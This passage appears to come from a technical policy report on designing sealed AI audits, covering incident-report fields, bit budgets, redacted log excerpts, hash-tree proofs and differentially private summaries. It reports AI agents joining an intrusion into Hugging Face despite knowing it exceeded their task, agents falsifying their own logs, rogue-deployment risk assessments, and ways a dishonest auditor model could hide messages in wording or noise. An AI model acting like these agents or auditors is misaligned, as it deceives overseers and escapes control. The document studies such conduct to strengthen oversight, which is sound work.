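
A confidence rating is more useful if the parties define each level by how the finding was checked. "High" could mean that a program recalculated the result, "medium" that two different models read the evidence and agreed, and "low" that one model read it once. A percentage chosen by the auditor would be harder to check.

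The last two fields give the suspected cause and a suggested remedy. Both are opinions, and the regulator should treat them as such.

### Closed fields and free text

A closed field limits the auditor to fixed options or numbers within a set range, while a free-text field lets it write its own words. Ten closed fields might carry about 33 bits in total. A 50-word note of about 65 tokens could carry nearly 1,100 bits, more than thirty times as much.

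Free text is valuable because no list of options covers everything. In the invented case of the grading script, the auditor might choose "reasoning text lowered the reward" from a list. That would be true whether the script penalised the model for mentioning the grader or for rambling. Both would break the pledge, but the first could teach a model to hide that it knows how it is being scored. A regulator would want to know which behaviour the script penalised, and the auditor could say so in one sentence of free text.

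The auditor might then add a second sentence about what else the script rewards. A general instruction to "explain the cause" would permit this, even though the developer wants to keep that information secret and the regulator doesn't need it. A dishonest auditor could also hide a message in its choice of words.

Even a one-sentence finding can reveal a secret. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how states might check an agreement to limit AI research, and suggests that an AI reviewer could screen a developer's code, experiment logs and documents, and release only findings about compliance. Its sample finding is that the code "implements a novel training algorithm" and is therefore restricted research, which would be useful information to a rival. Choosing the same phrase from a drop-down list would reveal just as much, so the developer has to read every option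 as if the auditor had already chosen it.

The parties can keep some of the value of free text by including "other" among the options. When the auditor chooses it, the overseer learns that none of the other options fit and can question the developer. If the same gap keeps appearing, the parties can add an option for it before the next audit.

Closed fields also let an ordinary program check the form. The program can confirm that the dates fall within the training run, that the number of breaches does not exceed the sample, and that the model's label appears in the plan. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) shows why another AI model should not do this check. The researchers took six files of evidence about tasks on computer networks and made four altered copies of each. Every copy was correctly formatted but had one visible defect, such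 as an outdated snapshot or an observation that a later one contradicted.

Two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, read every file three times and accepted all 24 altered copies. A simple rule-based checker rejected all 24 and accepted the six originals. The researchers had written the checker for exactly the four kinds of defect in the altered copies, so its perfect score doesn't show how it would handle defects that nobody anticipated. Larger models might also have done better. But many errors in a form are predictable, and a program written to check for them will catch them every time.

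### The forms regulators already use

Developers of the most advanced models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out one way to do this. The European Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025).

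act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's guide, lists nine items. They are the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence, the company's response, its recommendations to the authorities, a root cause analysis, and any related patterns, such as near misses. The first report covers the first seven. It is due within two days if an incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. The company then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

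A sealed audit could follow the same pattern, with a short early release and a fuller one once the auditor has traced the cause. It would need a field to mark each report as initial, intermediate or final, and the law firm points out that the Commission's template has no clear place for this.

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires much less. The text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) lists four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The developer has 15 days to report, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

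The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a longer list in its 2025 common reporting framework, which has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, and aims to make incidents comparable between countries. The European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), draft guidance on a separate duty to report incidents involving high-risk systems, says EU monitoring should align with the OECD's framework wherever possible. The draft form for reporting those incidents has five sections, according to OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* (2025).

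The table compares the European code and the Californian law with the fields of an audit finding and shows who could supply each answer.

| Information | EU code | SB 53 | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule concerned | No separate item | Reasons the incident qualifies | The auditor for an agreed rule, lawyers for a legal duty |
| Model and version | The model involved | Only whether it was in internal use | The auditor |
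| Dates | Start and end | Date of the incident | The auditor, if the logs are complete |
| What happened | Chain of events | Short statement | The auditor for events on the developer's systems |
| Harm and victims | Yes | No separate item | People outside |
| Evidence | Description of what is available | No | The auditor |
| Confidence | No | No | The auditor |
| Cause | Root cause analysis | No | The auditor for technical causes, people for management failures |
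| Remedy | The company's response and recommendations | No | The auditor can suggest one, the regulator decides |

Most items in both forms call for free text. That is less risky when the company writes the report, because its staff can leave out trade secrets. An enclave auditor has read everything and may not know which details are sensitive, so its form has to place tighter limits on what it can write.

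Neither form would have exposed the grading script. The European deadlines all concern actual harm or security breaches, and the script had caused neither. California's law covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A model trained by the script might one day do that, but the faulty training would not qualify by itself. Goyal and colleagues note that SB 53 did not require a report even when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. A sealed audit can find a broken rule before anyone is harmed, so its form has to record that rule in place of the victims an incident form records.

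The public learns much less than the regulator does. California's incident reports are exempt from its public records law, and the state will publish only anonymised totals, starting in January 2027. The news outlet CalMatters (2025) reports that these totals will not show which models pose the threats.

### Answers that only people can give

An enclave auditor can reconstruct what the developer's systems did but cannot see what happened to a customer or a hospital. The EU code therefore requires developers to monitor news reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give users a way to report problems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

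Intent is also hard to establish from files. A log may show that an engineer opened the grading script in March, but not whether the engineer understood what it did. The auditor can report that it found "no sign of knowledge in the records supplied", and someone then has to interview the engineer.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code that covers serious incidents, warns that relevant information is often scattered and that a company may have lost or overwritten it by the time it notices a problem. The developer should therefore save and hash its logs as it creates them. If it waits until an audit begins, the auditor may have to leave the dates or the cause blank.

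But bringing in people does not guarantee good answers. Goyal and colleagues report that the only outside investigation after the Hugging Face break-in was by three researchers who worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information.

### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires yearly audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each company hires and pays an outside auditor, who fills in a template written by the European Commission.

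For each legal duty, the auditor reaches one of three conclusions: "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". The overall opinion uses the same scale, and one negative conclusion makes it negative. If the overall opinion is "positive with comments" or "negative", the auditor must recommend specific measures. The company then has a month to adopt them or explain why it will not.

The company must also publish the report, but it may first remove confidential information and details that would create security risks. The Commission and the national regulator still receive the complete version and the reasons for the removals. A sealed audit could produce both versions from one form if the parties marked each field as public or confidential before anyone knew which answers would be embarrassing.

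In the first reports, from late 2024, auditors often had to measure a company against its own interpretation of the law, because many of the Act's duties depend on words such as "reasonable". Some auditors also gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. The plan should therefore define each rule precisely, and the audit form should include "no conclusion" as an option, with a list of permitted reasons.

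The overall opinion was also too crude to be very useful. A company that failed one minor duty received the same "negative" as one that failed many, so a regulator had to read the conclusions on individual duties to tell them apart.

### METR's reports on four companies

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, tried a staged approach. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their private reasoning, and information about how it used and monitored AI.

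METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, and could have details about themselves removed or anonymized. Finally, METR published a report in May, concluding that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust.

The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. METR made minor edits in response to their comments. It calls this a meaningful improvement over some earlier agreements, which required it to submit reports for approval.

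METR also acknowledges that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Any company could withdraw silently, for any reason, until it had approved its first non-public fact. The companies with the worst results would have had the strongest motive to leave, and readers could not have known if one had.

METR disclosed a removal only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it admits was subjective. Some details that supported its main claims were removed without any note. METR needed good relations with the companies, so it objected to relatively few removals. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, but it stands by its conclusions. One reader commented under METR's online summary that the evaluator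 needs the arrangement more than the company does.

A sealed audit could avoid some of these problems. The parties would fix the fields in advance, so the auditor would not have to bargain over each fact, and it would have no working relationship to protect. If the overseer also published a list of audits that had begun, everyone could see when a company dropped out. But a company that cannot withdraw quietly may refuse to join a voluntary scheme.

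METR's main conclusion would also have been hard to fit into a fixed form, because it combined evidence about what the agents could do, whether they might try it, and whether the safeguards would stop them. Individual incidents fit a form more easily. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) assesses incidents with questions such as how far an agent knowingly went beyond its user's instructions and what it did to avoid detection. An enclave auditor could answer both on a fixed scale without describing the agent's task.

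### A completed report

In the invented case, the auditor found 412 breaches in 10,000 sampled training episodes. Its report could look like this:

| Field | Entry | Ceiling in bits | What it reveals | What the regulator can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule concerned | Pledge not to reward private reasoning for its content | 3.0 | Which promise the developer broke | Look for a matching legal duty |
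| Model and version | Run B, a label fixed in the plan | 0 | Nothing new | Tie an order to the exact weights |
| Dates | March to April 2026 | 6.3 | Roughly when this training took place | Check time limits and ask who was in charge |
| What happened | Reasoning text lowered the reward | 3.0 | The general kind of fault | Ask for the grading rule |
| Task type | Office software | 3.0 | One ingredient of the training mix | Choose which abilities to test again |
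| Extent | About 400 of 10,000 episodes | 6.7 | The scale of the breach | Judge how urgent the case is |
| Evidence type | Source code, logs and recalculated rewards | 3.0 | Which records the developer keeps | Request those records |
| Confidence | High | 2.0 | That a program confirmed the result | Act without repeating the audit |
| Suspected cause | Grading script | 3.0 | That scripts grade some of the tasks | Ask whether other runs used the script |
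| Remedy | Correct the script and retest the model | 3.0 | Little | Propose or order a fix |

The ceilings are based on eight options in most lists, four levels of confidence, and three checkboxes for the type of evidence. The dates can be any first and last month within a year, which makes 78 combinations. The extent is rounded to the nearest hundred.

The total is about 33 bits. Four such reports a year could reveal 132 bits, slightly more than the 128-bit budget in the earlier example, even before counting errors. Dropping the task type would bring the yearly total down to 120.

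The task type is also the field the developer would most like to drop, because it reveals more when combined with the extent. If about 4% of all episodes were faulty and all of those involved office software, then office software made up at least 4% of the training episodes. If the form also said that 69% of office tasks were affected, a rival could divide 4% by 69% and learn that office work made up about 6% of the run, which the developer wanted to hide. The parties therefore need to check which secrets someone could calculate by combining fields.

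With this report, a regulator could demand the script, order tests of the model, or ask the developer to correct its training. The developer could dispute one entry without rejecting the rest, for example by accepting the count but arguing that the script ran only in April. A fine would require more evidence, because no field shows whether anyone at the company knew what the script was doing.

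## Redacted excerpts of evidence

The incident report on the grading script did not establish whether anyone at the company knew what the script was doing. Suppose the auditor then finds a comment that an engineer added to the script in March: "penalises any mention of the grader, fix after launch". The auditor could report only "signs of knowledge", but the developer would dispute the phrase. If the auditor releases the comment itself, the regulator can question the engineer about it and decide whether leaving the script in place was negligent.

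### Why an excerpt persuades

An excerpt lets the overseer interpret the evidence independently, while an overseer that sees only a summary cannot separate the evidence from the auditor's interpretation of it.

The best recent example comes from human investigators. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research examined the records at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that agents joined the attack although they recognised that it went beyond their task. They quote one agent's private reasoning that the attack was "outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The quotation shows what the agent knew and how it excused itself, and readers who think the investigators were too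 harsh or too lenient can use the same text to argue their case.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, gives a more general reason for releasing evidence. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so an evaluator's conclusion depends heavily on judgement. Outsiders who receive only the conclusion cannot work out a safety standard from it.

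A striking quotation also seems typical even if it is the only one of its kind, so it needs a count of similar cases beside it. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered warning a human. They found between three and six, none of which gave a warning, and quoted some of them. Without the count, readers might have concluded from the quotations that agents often considered warning someone.

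### From the log to the release

The auditor first chooses which passages to release. In the invented case, it has 412 faulty episodes and may release log entries for two. There are 84,666 possible pairs, so the choice alone could carry about 16 bits. Taking the first two episodes in the sample's order, as with the hashes of suspect data, closes that channel and stops the auditor from picking the two that look worst.

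Next, the auditor masks the secret parts. The overseer learns more from a label such as "[task text]" than from a black bar, because the label identifies the kind of content it covers. The masks should also follow a rule, because if the auditor could decide separately whether to cover each of 650 tokens on a page, the pattern of masks could carry 650 bits.

Even with both rules, the visible text can reveal a lot. Under the counting rule, a 40-token line can carry up to about 660 bits, twenty times as many as the whole ten-field incident report. Copying from a fixed file prevents the auditor from inventing words, but the copied passage may contain a secret.

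Sometimes the wording itself must stay secret, as with raw private reasoning, which a rival could use to train its own model. The auditor can then paraphrase, provided it says so. This protects the wording but weakens the evidence, because the overseer must again rely on the auditor's interpretation.

Someone then approves the excerpt for release or sends it back. Finally, the auditor states what it removed, in enough detail for the overseer to judge whether the gaps matter. "Two numbers removed, both reward weights, neither needed to establish the breach" is much more useful than "redacted for confidentiality".

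### The investigation at OpenAI

On 29 July, OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. The questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked. OpenAI planned a two-day visit, then invited the team back twice, for a total of six days.

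OpenAI agreed at the start that the team could publish the scope and main terms of the arrangement. OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The team took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the records.

The private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim snippets of the agents' reasoning. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version. The investigators chose the thirty they considered most important and paraphrased some of the others. They used a simple notation:

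| Mark | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Quotation marks | The agent's own words |
| Curly brackets | The investigators' paraphrase of the agent's words |
| Angle brackets inside a paraphrase | The investigators were unsure what this part meant |
| Square brackets | A replacement for something removed |

The angle brackets are worth copying because they restore some of the ambiguity that a paraphrase usually hides by reading more smoothly than the original. In one case the investigators left out a snippet because they were so unsure of its meaning that a paraphrase would have looked more precise than their understanding was.

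The report's first page has a redaction summary statement. According to the statement, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions" except where the report notes it. METR and OpenAI also tried to agree on wording to describe each redaction where it occurred. METR had used a similar statement in its earlier report on four companies.

Unlike a black bar, such a statement gives readers the word of someone who has seen both versions. But it covers only the conclusions the team reached. Redacted information that was unimportant to the seven answers could still be very important to a question that OpenAI had excluded.

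One redaction shows how much readers may still have to take on trust. The investigators wanted to know how much agent activity was missing from their transcripts because of resets, which wipe part of an agent's record. One calculation gave 7.5%. They published an estimate of 3% to 4% and said the first figure was too high, but had to withhold the reasons. A separate check gave a similar answer to their published estimate, but nobody outside can examine the correction.

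The redactions also took time. OpenAI sent comments on the first draft on 2 August and returned redactions to later drafts on 12, 20 and 24 August. The report came out on 26 August, alongside OpenAI's own account, which the investigators had not seen. If the parties agreed on masking rules in advance, an enclave could avoid most of these rounds, but they would have to write the rules before anyone had read the material.

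### The critics and the reply

Critics argued against calling the investigation independent, because OpenAI had set the dates and the questions, could remove text, and could decline to invite the team next time. Some also objected that the investigators never saw how the agents' cooperation began and could not query the internal model behind about 95% of the activity. One critic suggested a law requiring companies, after a sufficiently serious incident, to give neutral investigators the kind of access that air-crash investigators have. Others thought the report, despite its limits, was far better than having only OpenAI's version.

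Wijk and colleagues conceded part of this before anyone raised it. They write that METR needs good relations with the companies, and that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident. These concerns affected their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. OpenAI's comments also led them to change emphasis and tone in places. They still stand by their substantive claims, and they credit OpenAI with answering questions openly and supplying more data when asked.

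That is a fair defence of what the report contains, but no choice of excerpts could answer the objection about scope. METR gave a similar defence of its earlier evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. Sato, who works at METR, listed the removed material, including some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and said the removals had not affected the conclusions or the tone. But Sato called OpenAI's review reasonable for a public document that was not meant as formal oversight. A regulator's finding would be formal oversight, so the same arrangement would be harder to justify.

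### Redaction terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic writes its own risk reports and decides what to hide from the public, and METR reads a fuller version and comments. When METR (2026) reviewed the risk report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, it judged the redactions, including their scope and whether Anthropic's stated reasons for them were good. A sealed audit could also use a second reader to report on its redactions without revealing what they hide.

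A second reader can find blacked-out passages more easily than facts that were never in the document. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's February report, but METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave out other non-public evidence. It did criticise the report's argument. METR (2026) had already found in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey.

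In October, Anthropic began giving six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some evidence must stay private because it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications. It can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

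In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay can matter as much as a redaction if the overseer has to decide before a model's release.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), released on 5 November, was the first test of how much such terms can remove. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether its own findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR disclosed that they did. It published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could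 help other developers move faster.

METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is more useful than a one-sentence statement because a regulator can see from it which documents to demand. A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also shows that a reviewer can still express disagreement when material is redacted. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

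Readers had to decide how much weight to give evidence they could not see. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) took the redactions as a sign that METR's full case was stronger than its public one, and suggested that Congress demand the complete report. The hidden evidence may be less decisive than this reading implies. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together.

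### Guessing what is under the mask

Redacting a word leaves the surrounding text, which can help a reader guess it. In the invented case, the auditor releases the line "if reasoning mentions grader, subtract [redacted]". If a rival knows that such penalties are usually one of ten round numbers, the redaction hides at most 3.3 bits.

The investigation at OpenAI offers a mild example of two documents that each explain a little of what the other masks. Wijk and colleagues replaced part of one agent's name with "[big]". In a summary published the next day, Greenblatt (2026) adds that this agent had a larger budget than its predecessor, which suggests what "big" refers to. The figure is still secret, and the hint probably does no harm.

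Language models can now make this kind of inference with little effort. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, studied interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing identifying details. Off-the-shelf models with web search linked six of 24 interviews to particular scientific works, which in some cases was enough to identify the interviewee. The models could work from the scientists' descriptions of their research, which a list of forbidden names would not have covered.

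In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Paleka and colleagues tried to match people's writing under one online identity to their profile under another. With both methods tuned so that 90% of their claimed matches were right, the LLM system found up to 68% of the true matches, while the best older method found almost none.

How easily someone can be identified from a redacted excerpt depends on how much context remains. Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023) found in *Anonymity at Risk?* that models could often name the person in an anonymised Wikipedia article but did poorly with anonymised Swiss court rulings. Those models are now old, so the finding about court rulings may no longer hold. Still, a log entry about spreadsheet work probably offers fewer clues than a scientist's account of a research project, unless the spreadsheet belongs to a customer.

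The width of a mask can also leak information. Bland, Iyer and Levchenko (2022), in *Story Beyond the Eye*, recovered names from PDF files even after the text under the black bars was gone, because the exact positions of the remaining letters revealed the width of the missing word. An enclave should therefore release plain text and give every mask in a category the same label, however long the hidden text is.

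Before the release, a second model inside the enclave can try to guess the masked values. If it guesses a value correctly more often with the excerpt than without it, the auditor should mask more of the surrounding text. This test catches careless masks but cannot prove that the others are safe, because a rival may know things about the industry that the second model does not.

### True excerpts that mislead

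*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of one Anthropic report. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate but gave readers a firmer impression than the full text would have.

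Selected excerpts can mislead even when nobody intends them to. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To see what was missing, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board the agents had used to communicate and looked for the transcript each one came from. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators found the transcripts for only three of those. A larger check by OpenAI suggested that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

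For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts selected with a simple search that anyone could understand. The investigators repeated the test on the enlarged collection and could link 99 of 100 messages to an agent in it. They substantially rewrote the report as a result. Even if every quotation in the earlier drafts was accurate, the overall picture in those drafts came from a minority of the evidence.

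An enclave auditor could run this test itself. It would take random entries from one set of records, look for the counterpart of each in another set, and release the share of entries that had one. Reporting this number takes few bits, and the overseer learns from it what the excerpts were selected from.

It also matters who selects the excerpts. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so Wijk and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol read them and suggest passages. Copies of the same model had carried out about 5% of the attack. They found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and in one write-up it failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. They saw no sign that it had lied, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

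In a sealed audit, no person can open the transcripts to check the auditor's work, so a sympathetic auditor could leave out the worst passages and the overseer would have no way to tell. Using two auditors built on models from different companies, each selecting excerpts separately, would make such omissions less likely.

### When the log itself is false

The investigators also found that in at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, an agent had caused the record to show a false result for something it did. These were small, obvious experiments, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI had stated that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no evidence to the contrary. Even a complete and faithful copy of a transcript could therefore contain results that one of the company's own agents had falsified.

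An excerpt can be no more accurate than the record it comes from. In October, METR argued that companies should protect the tools that record AI behaviour as security-critical infrastructure, since AI systems have begun to cover up misbehaviour. The auditor can also compare records from different machines. In the invented case, recalculating the rewards also tests the log, and the auditor should mention the recalculation in the release.

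### Proving that an excerpt is genuine

An overseer who receives two lines from a log will want to know that nobody has altered them. If the developer committed to the log with an ordinary hash, the overseer would need the whole file to check this. A hash tree, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle devised in the 1970s, lets the overseer check the lines without the rest of the log, because it hashes the pieces separately and then hashes those hashes together.

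Take a log entry of four lines, of which the parties want to reveal only the last two:

| Line | Text in the log | What the overseer receives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Task: reconcile the payroll sheet for a named customer | [task text] |
| 2 | Mode: training | [settings] |
| 3 | Reasoning mentions grader: yes | Reasoning mentions grader: yes |
| 4 | Penalty applied: yes | Penalty applied: yes |

Before the audit, the developer picks a random value r for each line and calculates:

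h₁ = Hash(r₁, line 1), and h₂, h₃ and h₄ in the same way

h₁₂ = Hash(h₁, h₂)

h₃₄ = Hash(h₃, h₄)

root = Hash(h₁₂, h₃₄)

The developer commits to the root. Later the enclave releases lines 3 and 4, their random values r₃ and r₄, and h₁₂. The overseer calculates h₃ and h₄ from the lines and their random values, combines them into h₃₄, and hashes that with h₁₂. If the result equals the root, the two lines have not changed since the commitment. Changing "yes" to "no" in either line would give a different root, and no known computer could find another text that produces the same root.

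The random values stop the overseer from guessing the hidden lines, as they do with the hashes of suspect records.

The proof stays small even for a long log. To prove that one entry belongs to a log of 10,000, the enclave needs to release at most 14 extra hashes, which total less than half a kilobyte. The proof can cover a single number within a line, as in the excerpt from the grading script, only if the developer hashed that number separately. The method does not work for a paraphrase, because its words were never in the file.

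The proof also does not show what the hidden lines mean. If line 2 had been "Mode: test run, result discarded", the penalty would never have affected the model and there might be no breach, but lines 3 and 4 would still match the root. The auditor cannot use the tree to detect a record that the developer left out before hashing, or one that was false from the start.

An enclave can close part of this gap. Its attestation identifies the program that chose the excerpts, so the parties can agree on one that always takes the first two faulty episodes in the sample and shows every line except the task text. The overseer then knows that nobody picked the lines to support a particular conclusion, at least within the files the developer committed.

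A redactable signature also shows who vouches for the record. An ordinary digital signature covers a whole document and becomes invalid if someone removes a word. *Homomorphic Signature Schemes* (Johnson, Molnar et al., 2002) describes schemes that let anyone remove parts of a signed document and still show that the rest was validly signed. In a simple version, the signer signs the root of a hash tree. If the machine that records the training signs each entry as it writes it, the developer has much less time to change anything.

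*Content Extraction Signatures* (Steinfeld, Bull and Zheng, 2001) describes a scheme in which the signer can also specify which parts of a document must accompany which others in an excerpt. A logging machine could require the "Mode" line to accompany every penalty, so that an excerpt showing a penalty without that line would fail the check. This protects only context that somebody recognised as important before the audit began.

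## Differentially private summaries

A differentially private summary gives the overseer only totals and trends, not the individual log entries that redacted excerpts show. Random noise added to the figures hides any one entry. The format works well for measuring how common a breach is, but it is nearly useless for showing that something happened once.

### What counts as one record

Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them contains a record the other lacks. Let M be the program that turns a dataset into a release, and let S be any set of possible releases. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, give the standard definition. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every S,

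P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Adding or removing one record can multiply the chance of any result by at most e^ε, which is about 2.7 at ε = 1 and 1.1 at ε = 0.1. The second parameter, δ (delta), is a small allowance for exceeding that limit, often one in a million. Simple counts do not need it. The guarantee holds whatever the reader already knows.

Before choosing ε, the parties have to decide what counts as one record, because the guarantee covers only one record at a time. In the invented case of the grading script, a record could be a training episode, a document or a customer. Suppose they choose the episode, and one customer's data appears in 50 episodes. Removing that customer changes 50 records, so at ε = 1 the odds could change by a factor of up to e^50, which is effectively no protection. To protect the customer at ε = 1, the auditor would have to count each customer only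 once or add 50 times as much noise.

The developer might prefer to treat each grading script and all the episodes it graded as one record. The noise would then have to hide whether a script responsible for 412 breaches was in the data, so the overseer could learn nothing useful from the count.

A report can easily be vague about whether its privacy guarantee covers a record or a user. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin et al., 2025) describes a Google system that treats each upload from a device as one record. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025), a blog post about the same system, calls its guarantee "user-level". Both descriptions are right if each user uploads once. If someone uploads ten recordings, the guarantee for that person weakens from ε = 1 to ε = 10.

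### Adding noise to a count

Adding or removing one episode changes the count of 412 breaches by at most 1, a figure known as the count's sensitivity. The Laplace method adds random noise with a scale of sensitivity/ε, which at ε = 1 is 1. The chance that the noise exceeds t in either direction is

P(|noise| > t) = e^(−εt)

This probability falls to 5% when t is 3.0, so the released number is within about 3 of the truth 95% of the time. The overseer would usually read a number between 409 and 415.

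The method satisfies the definition because each step of 1 away from the curve's centre makes a value e^ε times less likely. When ε is 1, a reading of 414 is therefore about 2.7 times as likely if the true count is 412 as if it is 411, and no other reading's likelihood differs by a larger factor between the two counts.

This noise barely reduces the precision of the overseer's estimate for the whole run, because the sampling error is already much larger. Even the exact count of 412, when used for that estimate, has a margin of error of nearly 40 episodes in either direction.

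The Google system produces such counts from text inside an enclave. A small language model reads one transcript from a voice recorder app and assigns it a topic. The software resets the model between transcripts. An ordinary program adds up the topics, limits how much any upload can contribute, and adds the noise. Only the noisy totals leave the enclave. Google's staff can change the model's instructions without weakening the guarantee, because the limit and the noise apply to whatever the model outputs.

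An AI auditor that follows leads does not fit this pattern. One odd log entry could change which leads it follows and therefore the whole finding, and adding a little noise to the final number would not hide that entry's influence. The auditor can still investigate freely, but the summary has to come from a separate pass that asks the same agreed question about every episode.

The auditor also should not add the noise itself. A dishonest auditor could report 409 or 414 to send a hidden message, and anyone outside the enclave would attribute the difference to random noise. A short, attested program should draw the noise from a source of randomness that neither side can predict or control.

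### Fifty questions about the same episodes

Each further release about the same records weakens the guarantee. Kairouz and colleagues set out the basic rule, which is that the values of ε add up:

total ε = ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε₅₀

Fifty releases at ε = 1 give a total ε of 50. If all 50 answer the same question with fresh noise, the overseer can average them and get within about 0.4 of the truth 95% of the time. Rounding the average would give the exact count about 99% of the time.

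To keep the total ε at 1, each of the 50 releases would have to use ε = 0.02. The reported count would then be within about 150 of the true count 95% of the time, so the overseer could see the 412 breaches reported as anything from 262 to 562.

More refined formulas than simple addition help mainly when each ε is small. One that Kairouz and colleagues quote reduces the total for 50 releases at ε = 0.1 from 5 to about 4.2, if a δ of one in a million is acceptable. At ε = 1, the same formula gives 123, which is worse than the 50 from simple addition.

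Privacy losses add up only when the releases draw on the same records. If each monthly audit covers only that month's new episodes, each episode incurs a loss only once, but a customer whose data appears every month incurs one with every audit. If a question is repeated, the enclave can return its first noisy answer with no further privacy loss, provided it can look that answer up in a signed log.

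The parties also need a reliable record of how much ε they have used. Cheu and colleagues solve this by having the enclave service that holds the decryption keys record how often each upload has been used. Restarting the service to reset the record would also destroy the keys, leaving the data unreadable.

### Detecting a single event

Suppose the overseer wants to know whether an AI agent copied the model's weights to an outside server on one occasion, and only one log entry shows it. The overseer has some rule for deciding, from the release, whether to raise an alarm. Let S be the set of releases that would trigger it. The detection rate is then the chance of a release in S when the entry exists, and the false-alarm rate is the same chance when it doesn't. These are the two sides of the definition, so with δ = 0,

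detection rate ≤ e^ε × false-alarm rate

At ε = 1 and a 5% false-alarm rate, the overseer can detect the event at most 2.718 × 5% = 13.6% of the time. *Optimal Noise Adding Mechanisms for Approximate Differential Privacy* (2013) derives the limit in the same way, for a record present in only one of two datasets. No analysis of the release can exceed this limit, because a program that allowed a better test would not be ε-private.

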